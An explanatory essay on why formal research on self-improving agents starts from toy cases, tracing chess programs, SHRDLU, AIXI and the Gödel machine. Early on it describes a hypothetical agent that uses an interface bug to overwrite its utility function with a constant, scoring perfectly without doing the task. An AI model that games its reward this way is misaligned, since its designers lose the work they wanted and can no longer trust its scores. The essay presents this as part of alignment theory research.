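# Why formal work on self-improving agents starts with toy cases, and how far the results extend

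## What a toy case is, and what it leaves out

A self-improving agent is a computer program that chooses actions toward a goal and can change its own code or build its own replacement. The idea goes back at least to 1966, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" set off by machines able to design more capable machines. Programs that revise parts of themselves are now in practical use. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys several years of such programs, from agents that rewrite their own instructions to agents that retrain on their own output.

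One question in the mathematical study of self-improving agents is whether a program that rewrites itself many times will still pursue its original goal. This is very hard to prove about a program running on a real machine in an unpredictable world, so researchers usually begin with a toy case. A toy case is a deliberately simple and unrealistic setting in which a mathematician can work out the agent's behaviour exactly. Many sciences use toy models, and *Models in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists them alongside idealized and minimal models as overlapping kinds.

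### The basic terms

In the standard model, an agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent, take turns. The agent sends the environment an action, and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent's sensors pick up. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines an agent by its policy, so two programs that would act alike after every history count as the same agent, even if their code is different.

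A goal is what the agent is supposed to bring about. To calculate with it, theorists replace it with a utility function, which assigns numbers to histories. Everitt and colleagues score each step between 0 and 1 and add up the scores, multiplying each later score by a further factor of γ, a number less than 1. The total, u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, gives more weight to early success. An agent unsure of what will happen picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Words like "choose", "know" and "trust" in this literature are shorthand for such calculations and do not imply that the agent has a mind.

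An agent's utility function can differ from its designer's goal. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. The designer wants good chess moves, but a bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. From then on, it has a perfect score without playing chess.

That command is an act of self-modification. In the formal version, every action has one part that acts on the world and another that names the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that does not modify itself names its current policy again. The definition is broad enough to include both a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

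Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification under the 2016 definition. A program that runs Q-learning, a standard method for updating estimates of how good each action is, behaves differently as it gains experience, but a fixed rule, its policy, determines how experience changes its behaviour. Ren and colleagues, writing about present-day systems, describe an agent as a language model or similar model with its numerical parameters, plus a "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. They count a change to either part as self-improvement if the agent's own activity produced it and it is meant to last. Working memory that the agent discards at the end of a task does not count. A model that retrains on its own output has therefore improved itself in their sense, but under the 2016 definition it may only have followed its original policy, so a theorem about self-modification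 does not necessarily cover everything now called self-improvement.

A successor is the program an agent builds or turns itself into, and the original agent is the parent. For example, a program that has worked out a better version of its own code can overwrite itself, or it can copy the new version to a second machine, start it and shut itself down. The same code ends up running either way, and whether the step is wise depends on what that code will do, so theorists can treat changing oneself as building a successor. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time, because to an agent inside the world, its future self is one more part of that world. The comparison is less exact when the parent keeps running, since the two agents may get in each other's way.

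### Two kinds of simplification

Toy cases simplify in two ways that discussions often fail to distinguish. The first is to give the agent unlimited computing power. Theorists use the term "unbounded analysis" for working out what a program would do on a computer far larger than anyone could build. The second is to put the agent in an unrealistic setting, where the world is fully known, is smaller than the agent, doesn't change while the agent thinks, and interacts with the agent only through its sensors and actions.

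Limited computing power and uncertainty about the world can each occur without the other. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, has unlimited computing power but does not know which world it is in. A program that solves a small maze from a complete map knows its world perfectly and runs in an instant on a cheap computer. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* lists computational limits as one dimension on which agents differ, separate from learning and from uncertainty in sensing. The 2023 edition lists ten such dimensions in its section *Agent Design Space* and adds that a designer may consider them separately but must combine them to build an intelligent agent.

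| Assumption | What it makes provable | Real feature it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | The best action, by calculating every option; any statement that has a proof, by searching long enough | The cost of thinking, and the need to settle for approximate answers |
| Fully known world | The exact result of each action, deduced from the rules | Faulty sensors, missing facts, mistaken models |
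| Agent larger than its world | Claims that hold for every plan or every possible world, because the agent can go through them all | Models that leave things out; a true world that matches none of the agent's hypotheses |
| Turn-based time | Which action the agent will take, whatever time it needs to decide | Chances that pass and dangers that arise during thought |
| Agent walled off from its environment | A definite outcome for each action, which the agent can then maximise | Damage to the agent, copies of it, and its need to reason about itself |

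Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the assumptions about size and the wall with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on a screen and acts on only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in it can change how he thinks. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. A complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would already be as big as she is, so her model has to leave things out.

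In the usual mathematics of learning, an agent starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. This works well if the true world is on the list, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that otherwise the agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever and its estimates can be arbitrarily bad, even if its short-term predictions remain fairly good.

Standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, does not itself limit the program's size. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, point out that a designer can in principle keep enlarging such an agent until its capacity exceeds its environment's. They instead model the agent as a small program that a much larger computation runs as part of itself. Their example of the larger computation is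 Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that follow one simple local rule. Such an agent is smaller than its world whatever its capacity. The two kinds of simplification are therefore distinct but not quite independent, because in this model placing the agent inside the world also limits its computing power.

An agent completely separated from its environment could not rewrite itself, so toy cases of self-improvement make an exception. In the model used by Everitt and colleagues, half of each action names the agent's next policy. The agent can change itself at any step and in almost any way, which is more than a real program could do. The separation otherwise holds, since they assume that the agent's changes to itself do not affect what the environment sends back. Without the separation, even comparing two actions becomes awkward. An agent certain that it will not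 take some action gives that action probability zero, and the usual formula for the expected result of taking it then divides zero by zero.

The table's assumption of turn-based time matters more than it may seem to. Blair (2018), in *Tasks & Agent Types*, a university lecture, calls an environment static if it "doesn't change while the agent is deliberating". Chess without a clock is static by this definition, unlike traffic. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, tested how much current AI models depend on a static environment, using 50 web and game tasks such as winning a live auction before the bidding closes. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks when the environment froze during the model's computation, but 14% and 24% respectively when it kept moving.

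Slow servers account for only part of the drop. When each fragment of text the model generated took a fixed amount of simulated time, whatever the speed of the hardware, the two models still reached only 30% and 34%. More reasoning helped all six models compared while the clock was stopped, but had mixed effects once thinking took time. The designers picked tasks in which delay does harm, so the figures do not measure how much time pressure matters in ordinary work. They do give reason not to assume that an agent which performs well in turn-based time will perform well outside it. Running quick and slow reasoning together is a partial remedy. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), an agent that did so beat agents limited to either one as time pressure rose.

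### A world with two registers

One toy case, small enough to work through by hand, is a world with two registers that each store a whole number. The goal is to make the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Success pays $20, leaving the registers untouched pays nothing, and any other setting costs $1,000. A parent agent has to decide whether to build a successor that will set the registers.

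The answer takes a line of algebra. If one number is x, the other is 8 − x, and x(8 − x) = 12 has the solutions 2 and 6. A successor that gets the numbers right with probability p earns 20p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars on average. This beats doing nothing only when p is above about 98%, so the parent needs something close to a guarantee that the successor will get them right.

If each register holds a number from 0 to 15, a guarantee is easy to get. There are 16 × 16 = 256 settings, and two of them succeed: 2 and 6, or 6 and 2. The parent can check every setting in advance, work out which one the successor would write, and approve the successor if that setting is one of the two. It can do this without a general theory of when to trust another program.

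If the task instead calls for a sequence of ten settings, and the payoff depends on the whole sequence, there are 256¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10²⁴. A parent that checked a billion of them every second would need about 38 million years. The problem is this hard because the steps depend on one another; if each setting earned its payoff separately, the earlier list of 256 would still be enough. A parent that could work through every sequence would also have little reason to build a successor.

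The parent still knows all the rules, the registers still don't change while it thinks, and no number in them can harm it. It has lost only the ability to check everything, but that is enough to make trust a real problem. It now needs an argument that covers all the sequences at once, for instance that the successor will write nothing until it has proved that the result will succeed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, ask whether a parent that reasons by proof can approve a successor that reasons in much the same way. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study the same problem for agents that maximise expected utility.

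Setting two registers does not require a self-improving agent, and the agents that matter have limited time and partial knowledge and live inside the world they act on. How far results from this toy case extend to them may depend on which of its assumptions is false. If the false assumption is unlimited computing power, a real agent can perhaps approximate the ideal one and do the same things less well. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that approximation is enough for an agent inside its world, which they think faces some problems that are "different in kind". If they are right, a proof from a toy case could fail altogether for such an agent, and an obstacle found there could be an artefact of the simplification.

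## Two precedents: computer chess and the blocks world, 1950 to 1997

Chess is the usual example of a problem that someone first solved for an imaginary computer of unlimited power, and that real computers later handled well enough to beat people. Long before that, in the 1830s, the showman Johann Maelzel toured America with the Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Edgar Allan Poe argued in *Maelzel's Chess Player* (Southern Literary Messenger, April 1836) that no machine could play chess, and correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside the Turk.

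Poe also thought that a machine could not play chess. Gears can carry out arithmetic because each step follows from the one before. Poe saw no likeness between a chess player and Charles Babbage's calculating machine, because no chess move is determined by the last and nobody can say in advance what the opponent will do. He was right that the opponent's choice is open, but a machine can deal with this by checking every move the opponent could make.

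### Perfect play and practical play

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a procedure that plays chess perfectly and needs no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. A program lists every legal move, then every reply to each, and continues to the end of every possible game. Every game ends because the rules allow only 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move before a draw. The program then works backwards from the results. With White to move, a position is won for White if at least one move leads to a position that is won for White. With Black to move, it is won for White only if every move does.

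Searching every line of play is also hopeless in practice. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for a move and its reply. He also assumed 40 such pairs in a game, which makes 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines of play. He wrote that a machine examining a million of them per second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This understates the time, which works out to about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

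Some facts about perfect play can be proved without the search. Shannon proved that if players were allowed to pass, White could always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. Otherwise White passes, and Black, now in the mirror image of White's position, has no winning move either. The parent agent in the registers example needed this kind of argument, which covers every sequence without listing any. But the proof doesn't apply to ordinary chess, where a player has to move even when every move makes their position worse.

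To make a chess machine that could be built, Shannon proposed stopping the search after a few moves and estimating who was ahead. His evaluation function gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The king counted 200, more than everything else combined, so that losing it would count as losing the game.

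The program combines these estimates using a rule called minimax. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. In Shannon's illustration, the three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6 to White. The nine scores below are invented to produce those values.

| White's move | Scores after each of Black's replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +8, +2 | −7 |
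| C | −6, +9, −1 | −6 |

High scores favour White. Move C could lead to +9, but Black would choose the reply that leaves −6. The program takes the lowest score in each row, because Black picks the reply. It then plays A, the move with the highest of these three scores, because White picks the move. A deeper search alternates these two steps, working back from the last move considered to the current position.

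A program reading the table from left to right can skip four of the nine scores. Once it has found that A guarantees +1, the −7 at the start of row B is enough to reject B, whatever the other two replies score, and the −6 at the start of row C is enough to reject C. Programmers worked out this shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, after Shannon's paper. It finds the same value as the full search, and the reduction in work grows quickly with depth. Three moves for each side, with 30 choices at each move, lead to 30⁶, or about 730 million, final positions. If the program happens to try the best moves first, it has to score only about 54,000 of them.

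Shannon, who did not have the shortcut, calculated that a program doing a full search to this depth would take more than 16 minutes a move and still play weakly. He put more hope in selective search, which follows only promising lines. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked a chess master to think aloud, and the master considered just 44 positions before moving. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms put nearly exhaustive search ahead.

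Other experts also misjudged what was missing. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, replied to a critic of the field in a *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He expected that master-level chess would probably require programs to recognise general patterns on the board. He also mentioned a £250 bet on how far chess programs would come by 1978, which he lost.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It ran on 480 purpose-built chess chips and examined up to about 200 million positions a second. Its evaluation function weighed some 8,000 features, which its engineers tuned with the help of grandmasters. The design was still recognisably Shannon's. He had suggested stored openings and deeper search of forcing lines, and had considered building a special "chess organ" in hardware but thought it too expensive. The ideal program gave later programmers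 a framework that lasted 47 years, but little idea of how long the work would take or which improvements would matter most.

Shannon also noted that the designer of a chess program could in principle calculate every move the program will make, and so play as well as it does, but that the calculation would take far too long. The designer therefore has to trust the program without knowing its moves, much as a parent agent has to trust its successor. Shannon also considered a form of self-improvement, in which a higher-level program would adjust the evaluation function based on the results of past games. He thought this was possible, but the methods he knew of seemed impractical.

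### A world of blocks

Critics of toy cases can point to a different precedent, SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote between 1968 and 1970 as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The program conversed in typed English about toy blocks on a simulated table. A user could tell it to pick up a block bigger than the one it was holding, or ask whether and why it had touched any pyramid before moving the green one. It carried out the commands on a screen, answered the questions and asked for clarification when it could not work out what a sentence meant.

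Winograd (1971) explained in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* that earlier translation programs had failed because they contained no knowledge of their subject matter. In his example, city councilmen refused some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if the ending is "because they advocated revolution", it refers to the women. Readers can tell the difference only because they know about councilmen and revolutions. SHRDLU contained this sort of knowledge about blocks, and its routines for grammar, meaning and deduction could call one another in the middle of a sentence. Winograd wrote that the language routines did not depend on any special subject matter and that people had already adapted them to other uses.

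Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, thought blocks were a better subject than the games and puzzles of earlier work. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), they called such a setting a micro-world, a "fairyland" about which almost every statement would be false if applied to the real world. They compared using one to the way a physicist works. The physicist first assumes that a structure is perfectly rigid and frictionless, and finds that it offers infinite resistance to vibration at one frequency. This is absurd, but the physicist recognises it as the sign of a real resonance. A second model, with some damping, might show two finite resonances close together. Although the infinity was an artefact of the first model, it showed the physicist which frequencies to examine.

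Minsky and Papert planned to build many micro-worlds and learn "to knit them together". They wanted to include the knowledge about time, owning, giving and wanting that any six-year-old uses to understand a story, and hoped that a system with enough of this knowledge could learn more from books.

### Why the blocks world did not grow

In a 1985 book, the philosopher John Haugeland imagined offering SHRDLU a squirt gun in exchange for a big red block (The Universe of Discourse, *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds*, 2026). SHRDLU's vocabulary lacks the word "trade". Explaining it requires the word "free", which requires "act", which requires "people", with no natural place to stop. Haugeland thought SHRDLU's table-top resembled a real playroom about as much as a paper plane resembles a duck. He still credited Winograd's group with the important discovery that the world does not divide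 into independent fragments.

Even a child answering the offer would assume that a second squirt gun is worth less than the first. A programmer could not capture this simply by adding a general rule that a second item is worth less. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, pointed out in a 1998 *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH* that such a rule is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies. The exceptions have exceptions too, such as a person who already has too many marbles.

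Researchers tried to extend micro-worlds to everyday scenes, including a restaurant visit and a birthday party. In *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language* (1998), Dreyfus argued that this only moved the difficulty, because a program then had to decide which scene it was in. To do that, it would need all the everyday background that the micro-worlds had left out. He believed that this background consists of social skills that nobody could write down as a list of facts. In the 1980s, Winograd himself came to doubt that programs would ever come close to understanding language as humans do.

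The mathematician James Lighthill gave a different explanation in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which Britain's Science Research Council had commissioned. He admired Winograd's thesis but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for slow conversation about a table-top. He expected the same methods to fail in a wider world because of the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of combinations a program must consider. McCarthy replied that researchers had known about this problem from the beginning and that much of their work was on ways to reduce it.

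Faster machines and better search rescued chess programs but not SHRDLU, which suggests that the explosion was not the only obstacle. Nobody produced a program capable of general conversation by joining micro-worlds together. The programs that now converse freely are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text. The Universe of Discourse describes how one of them, Claude, responded to Haugeland's offer in an imaginary blocks world. Claude explained why it could not really accept a squirt gun, offered to supply a red block anyway, and later agreed to the trade with a joke about threatening pyramids. Although this was a single informal conversation, Claude's responses pass the test that Haugeland set.

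The outcome supports Dreyfus's view of micro-worlds but counts against his broader belief that natural conversation with computers was a mistaken goal. Lighthill was also partly right, since training a language model takes more computation than anyone had in 1973.

### How much the difference explains

Shannon simplified by assuming unlimited computing power. His ideal program and Deep Blue play the same game by the same rules and differ only in the amount of computation, so a programmer can restore realism gradually by limiting the search to a depth the machine can handle and watching how well it plays. Winograd instead used an unrealistic setting, the blocks world. It left out people, property and purposes, which are much of what people talk about, and more computation could not add them.

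A chess machine from 1914 fits this explanation. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a device that could always force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. Shannon remarked that this was relatively simple because explicit rules for good moves exist in that ending. No such rules exist for the whole game, and the device did not show how to play it.

Automatic theorem proving fits less well. Logicians had shown that any statement that follows from a set of axioms in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has a proof, so a program that tries every possible proof will eventually find it. Like Shannon's, this is an unbounded solution to the real task. Yet Lighthill reported that the combinatorial explosion had disappointed the hopes built on it, and Minsky and Papert saw the programs stall as soon as anyone relaxed the restrictions on what they were given.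 An ideal solution to the real problem was therefore not enough. Solving an easier problem can also help with the real one. Physicists treat structures as rigid and frictionless, which is unrealistic, but they know which terms to add back. Whether researchers have a workable way to undo a simplification may predict success better than the kind of simplification does.

People who make this comparison also judge the two programs by different standards. They call chess a success because computers came to play chess, and SHRDLU a failure because it did not lead to general conversation, though it did very well at talking about blocks. Shannon hoped that chess would be a "wedge" for harder problems, including translation and logical deduction, but Deep Blue could do neither. Lighthill classed both chess and block-stacking as small worlds in which researchers could avoid inessential detail.

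Both examples are also famous because of how they turned out, so we can't use them to estimate how often toy cases prove useful. They differ in other ways that could explain their outcomes. Progress in chess is easy to measure because a program wins or loses, and computer manufacturers spent heavily on chess because beating a strong human player would be good advertising.

Computer chess is a more limited precedent for self-improving agents than it appears. The rules of chess are fully known, the board doesn't change between moves, and no position can damage or rewrite the program that is playing. Real chess meets these conditions, so researchers never had to relax them between Shannon's work and Deep Blue. The only major assumption they had to drop was unlimited computing power.

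## AIXI and the Gödel machine: ideal agents with unlimited computation, 2000 to 2015

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has to learn the rules of its world, whereas a chess program is given them. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hutter's colleague at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, proposed the Gödel machine, which can also rewrite its own code. Both designs are precise enough to prove theorems about but far too slow to use, so researchers have tried to build smaller versions.

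### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter (2003) pointed out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would not make AI trivial. It would solve chess, because perfect chess is already a precise problem, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, which nobody has stated as precise problems. He offered AIXI as a definition that covers all of them.

Hutter began with a fully known, deterministic environment. If the agent's life is finite and its possible actions and percepts are finite in number, a program can check every possible behaviour and keep the one with the highest total reward. He remarked that this is easy only because the unrealistic assumption of a known world "has trivialized everything". He then let the environment behave randomly, with known probabilities, so that the agent had to maximise expected reward. Finally, he dropped the assumption that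 the probabilities are known.

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each program q takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. Its starting weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple worlds count for more than complicated ones, but no computable world is ruled out in advance. When a percept arrives, AIXI discards every program that would have produced a different one. Ray Solomonoff invented this kind of weighting in the 1960s to predict sequences of data, and Hutter extended it to agents that act.

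The complete rule for choosing an action fits on two lines:

best aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W

W = sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

Here k is the present step and m is the last step of the agent's life. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r, together called the percept. U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The second line contains the programs that reproduce everything that has happened so far, followed by one particular imagined future. W is the combined weight of these programs, which measures how probable that future is, and the square bracket contains the total reward that future would bring.

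The first line has the same structure as minimax in chess. Each "max" selects the agent's best action at one step. Each Σ adds up the results of all possible percepts, weighted by W, whereas a chess program assumes the reply that is worst for it. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action instead of its value.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 13, and the agent has one action left. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the shorter program is right, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. If the longer one is right, A gives 0 and B gives 10. The expected reward is 8/9 for A and 10/9 for B, so AIXI takes B, even though B will probably give no reward.

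Infinitely many programs fit any history. Some of them run forever without producing the next percept, and no algorithm can identify all of these. AIXI is therefore uncomputable, meaning that no computer of any size could carry out its rule exactly. Shannon's perfect chess program, by contrast, would be slow but would eventually finish.

### What the exact definition made provable

Because the rule is exact, mathematicians can prove how well it works. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) adapts Hutter's proof that AIXI's predictions become accurate. If the true environment is computable, the expected squared errors of all AIXI's predictions add up to at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 693. This total covers infinitely many steps, so the errors have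 to shrink towards zero.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee good actions. Hutter imagined an environment with a million actions, only one of which ever gives a reward. About 20 bits can identify that action, so total prediction error is at most about 14. An agent could still fail nearly a million times before finding the right action, while correctly predicting almost every failure.

Hutter's "heaven and hell" example is worse because the first mistake is permanent. The agent's first action is 0 or 1. In one environment, 0 leads to a reward at every later step and 1 leads to none. In the other, the results are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot do well in both, so no agent can approach the best possible score in every computable environment. Hutter proved that AIXI is at least Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in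 every environment and better in at least one. But both first actions in the heaven and hell example meet this standard.

A weakness found later is that AIXI's weights depend on the choice of U, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Hutter treated this choice as a minor detail. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) credits Laurent Orseau, Jan Leike and Hutter with showing that, for some choices of weights, AIXI does not eventually act optimally in every computable environment, contrary to an earlier conjecture. An agent that starts out nearly certain that an untried action leads to irreversible disaster will never try it, and so never learn otherwise. One remedy is to make the agent explore, for example by sometimes picking an environment at random, according to its weight, and acting for a while as if it were the true one.

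AIXI has also become a standard of comparison. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones, and by this definition AIXI has the highest possible score. The main difficulty, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), is that nobody can compute either AIXI or the score. Theorists continue to vary the definition. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces rewards with a more general utility function, which must be continuous to ensure that a best policy exists. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) predicts its total future reward without modelling the environment.

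All of this work assumes that a program could simulate the world but not the agent. AIXI's list of possible worlds therefore excludes AIXI itself and any world that contains it. Hutter's model also separates the agent completely from its environment, so AIXI cannot modify itself, and the theorems about it do not establish whether an agent should. Orseau and Mark Ring later defined an optimal agent that is part of its world. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) takes up their definition.

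### AIXI on small games

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. It first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its own future reward. Then, before each action, it runs every program with such a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate. This takes about t × 2^l steps per action. Even if l is only 100 bits, about 13 characters of text, 2^l is about 10³⁰.

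Veness and colleagues wanted an agent that would run on an ordinary workstation. They split AIXI's rule into planning and learning and replaced each part with an existing method. To plan, their agent samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones, as Go programs of the time did. It samples 250 to 25,000 futures per move in the games below. To learn, it uses a technique from data compression that combines many small models, each predicting the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. Models with a simple structure get more weight, as in AIXI.

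They tested the agent on eight small games without telling it the rules. In Tiger, for example, it can open one of two doors or listen for the tiger, and what it hears is right 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, it starts in a chair and must stand up before opening a door, but listening works only while it is seated. The last two columns compare the agent's planner with a simpler one that tries each first action, continues at random and averages the results.

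| Game | Steps of experience | Search time per move | Average reward, full planner | Average reward, simple planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
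| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With this much experience and search, the agent played all eight games optimally or nearly so. It matched or beat two earlier general learning programs wherever they could be compared. But it needed five million steps to learn a poker game with three cards, and careful planning made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. Veness and colleagues attributed the limited effect of planning to the modest set of games, in which learning an accurate model was more important.

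They also tried a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable.

One of AIXI's theorems, a limit on prediction error, still holds for the smaller agent in a weaker form. The limit applies to any weighted mixture of models, but the smaller agent predicts well only if one of its small models describes the environment well. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect this for real images or sound. AIXI also explores automatically, whenever the information is worth more over its whole lifetime than the reward it gives up to get it. The smaller agent looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, so its designers had to make it take random actions while it learned.

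Veness and colleagues used AIXI to decide what the two parts of their agent should approximate and how to fit them together. The methods that made the agent fast enough came from elsewhere, much as alpha-beta pruning and special hardware did in chess. The agent learns without changing its own program, so its success is not evidence about self-modification.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) drops both unlimited computing power and the fixed program. A Gödel machine runs on ordinary finite hardware for a lifetime of T steps. One part of its software, the solver, interacts with the environment and can be any program, including AIXItl. Another part, the proof searcher, looks for useful changes to the software, including to itself. The utility function, u, is the expected reward between now and step T. Searching for proofs leaves less time for everything else, so u accounts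 for the time spent on it.

The proof searcher starts with a set of axioms. They state how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what the memory held at the start (including the software itself), what the designers know about the environment, and how to calculate u. The searcher then writes candidate rewrites, each of which is a program that could replace some or all of the existing software. It may run a candidate only after proving this statement, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

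u[state at time t₁ with switchbit = 1] > u[state at time t₁ with switchbit = 0]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory, and t₁ is a moment in the near future. The candidate takes over at t₁ if the bit is 1; otherwise the existing software continues. The theorem is therefore that switching has a higher expected reward than continuing with the existing software. Once the searcher has a proof and enough time remains before t₁, it sets the bit to 1 and hands over control.

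Schmidhuber argues that the searcher will not accept a small improvement when waiting for a larger one would bring more reward, because continuing as it is includes continuing to search. Suppose that a rewrite would bring a reward of 10 but rule out a better one, worth 15, which the searcher would find later. If the extra search reduces the reward by 2, continuing is worth 13, so the target theorem is false for the first rewrite, and a searcher with true axioms cannot prove it. Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite "globally optimal" in this sense. The same proof covers all the later rewrites that the new software might make, because they affect the reward too.

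The condition also protects the machine's goal. Unlike the chess-playing agent that Everitt and colleagues imagined, a Gödel machine can change its utility function only after proving that the change is better according to the old one. It can still become simpler: if the best plan is to press a lever forever, it may delete its own proof searcher to press the lever faster.

"Globally optimal" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. It compares a rewrite with what the existing software would otherwise have done, so a mediocre rewrite can qualify if the existing searcher would never have found a better one. It also depends on the axioms, which Schmidhuber assumes are consistent. Consistent axioms can still be false, and a proof from false axioms may lead the machine to accept a harmful change. Finally, the guarantee applies only to rewrites that the machine accepts, so a Gödel machine that never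 finds a proof keeps its original solver indefinitely without violating the theorem.

### Why proofs of improvement are rare

The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore be unable to prove that some useful rewrites are useful. A related result, Rice's theorem, rules out any general method for deciding what programs will do. Schmidhuber thought that neither result was much of a problem in practice. He argued that a machine with a finite life faces a limited number of events, and that if a rewrite can't be proved useful, "then humans cannot do much either".

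The last point is doubtful, because people adopt many improvements without proof. They try a change, watch what happens and go back if it doesn't work. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber had built programs that undid changes to themselves if reward did not come faster afterward. The Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines of 2025 also rely on tests instead of proofs.

Time is a more serious obstacle than undecidability. The initial searcher tests small programs that write proofs and divides its time among them according to a probability P, which is higher for shorter programs. In round i, every program with P of at least 1/2^i runs for 2^i × P steps. In round 10, a program with probability 1/4 gets 256 steps and one with probability 1/1,024 gets a single step. If a program can write the required proof in f steps, the search finds that proof in roughly f/P steps.

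Schmidhuber could prove that the search has the best possible order of growth because P does not depend on how hard the problem is. But for a program that takes 100 binary choices to write, 1/P is about 10³⁰. Even if that program could write the proof in a thousandth of a second, the search would take around 4 × 10¹⁹ years. A Gödel machine can speed up its searcher, but it first has to find a proof with the slow one. Schmidhuber ended by asking which theorems designers should add as axioms to give the machine a head start.

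Some proofs would be short. If a change doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes hardly any time to make, the machine can prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating either side of the target theorem exactly. Proving that a new way of learning is better is much harder, because the proof has to cover the machine's remaining lifetime in an uncertain environment and compare the new method with what the old software would have done in the same time.

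Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, call the Gödel machine a "theoretical ceiling" for self-improvement. They say early self-modifying systems progressed slowly because they had to search huge numbers of low-level programs or neural network settings, and that language models make this search much smaller. A Gödel machine would still have to judge the candidate rewrites, however good their source, and it is likely to get stuck at that step.

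### Work on an implementation

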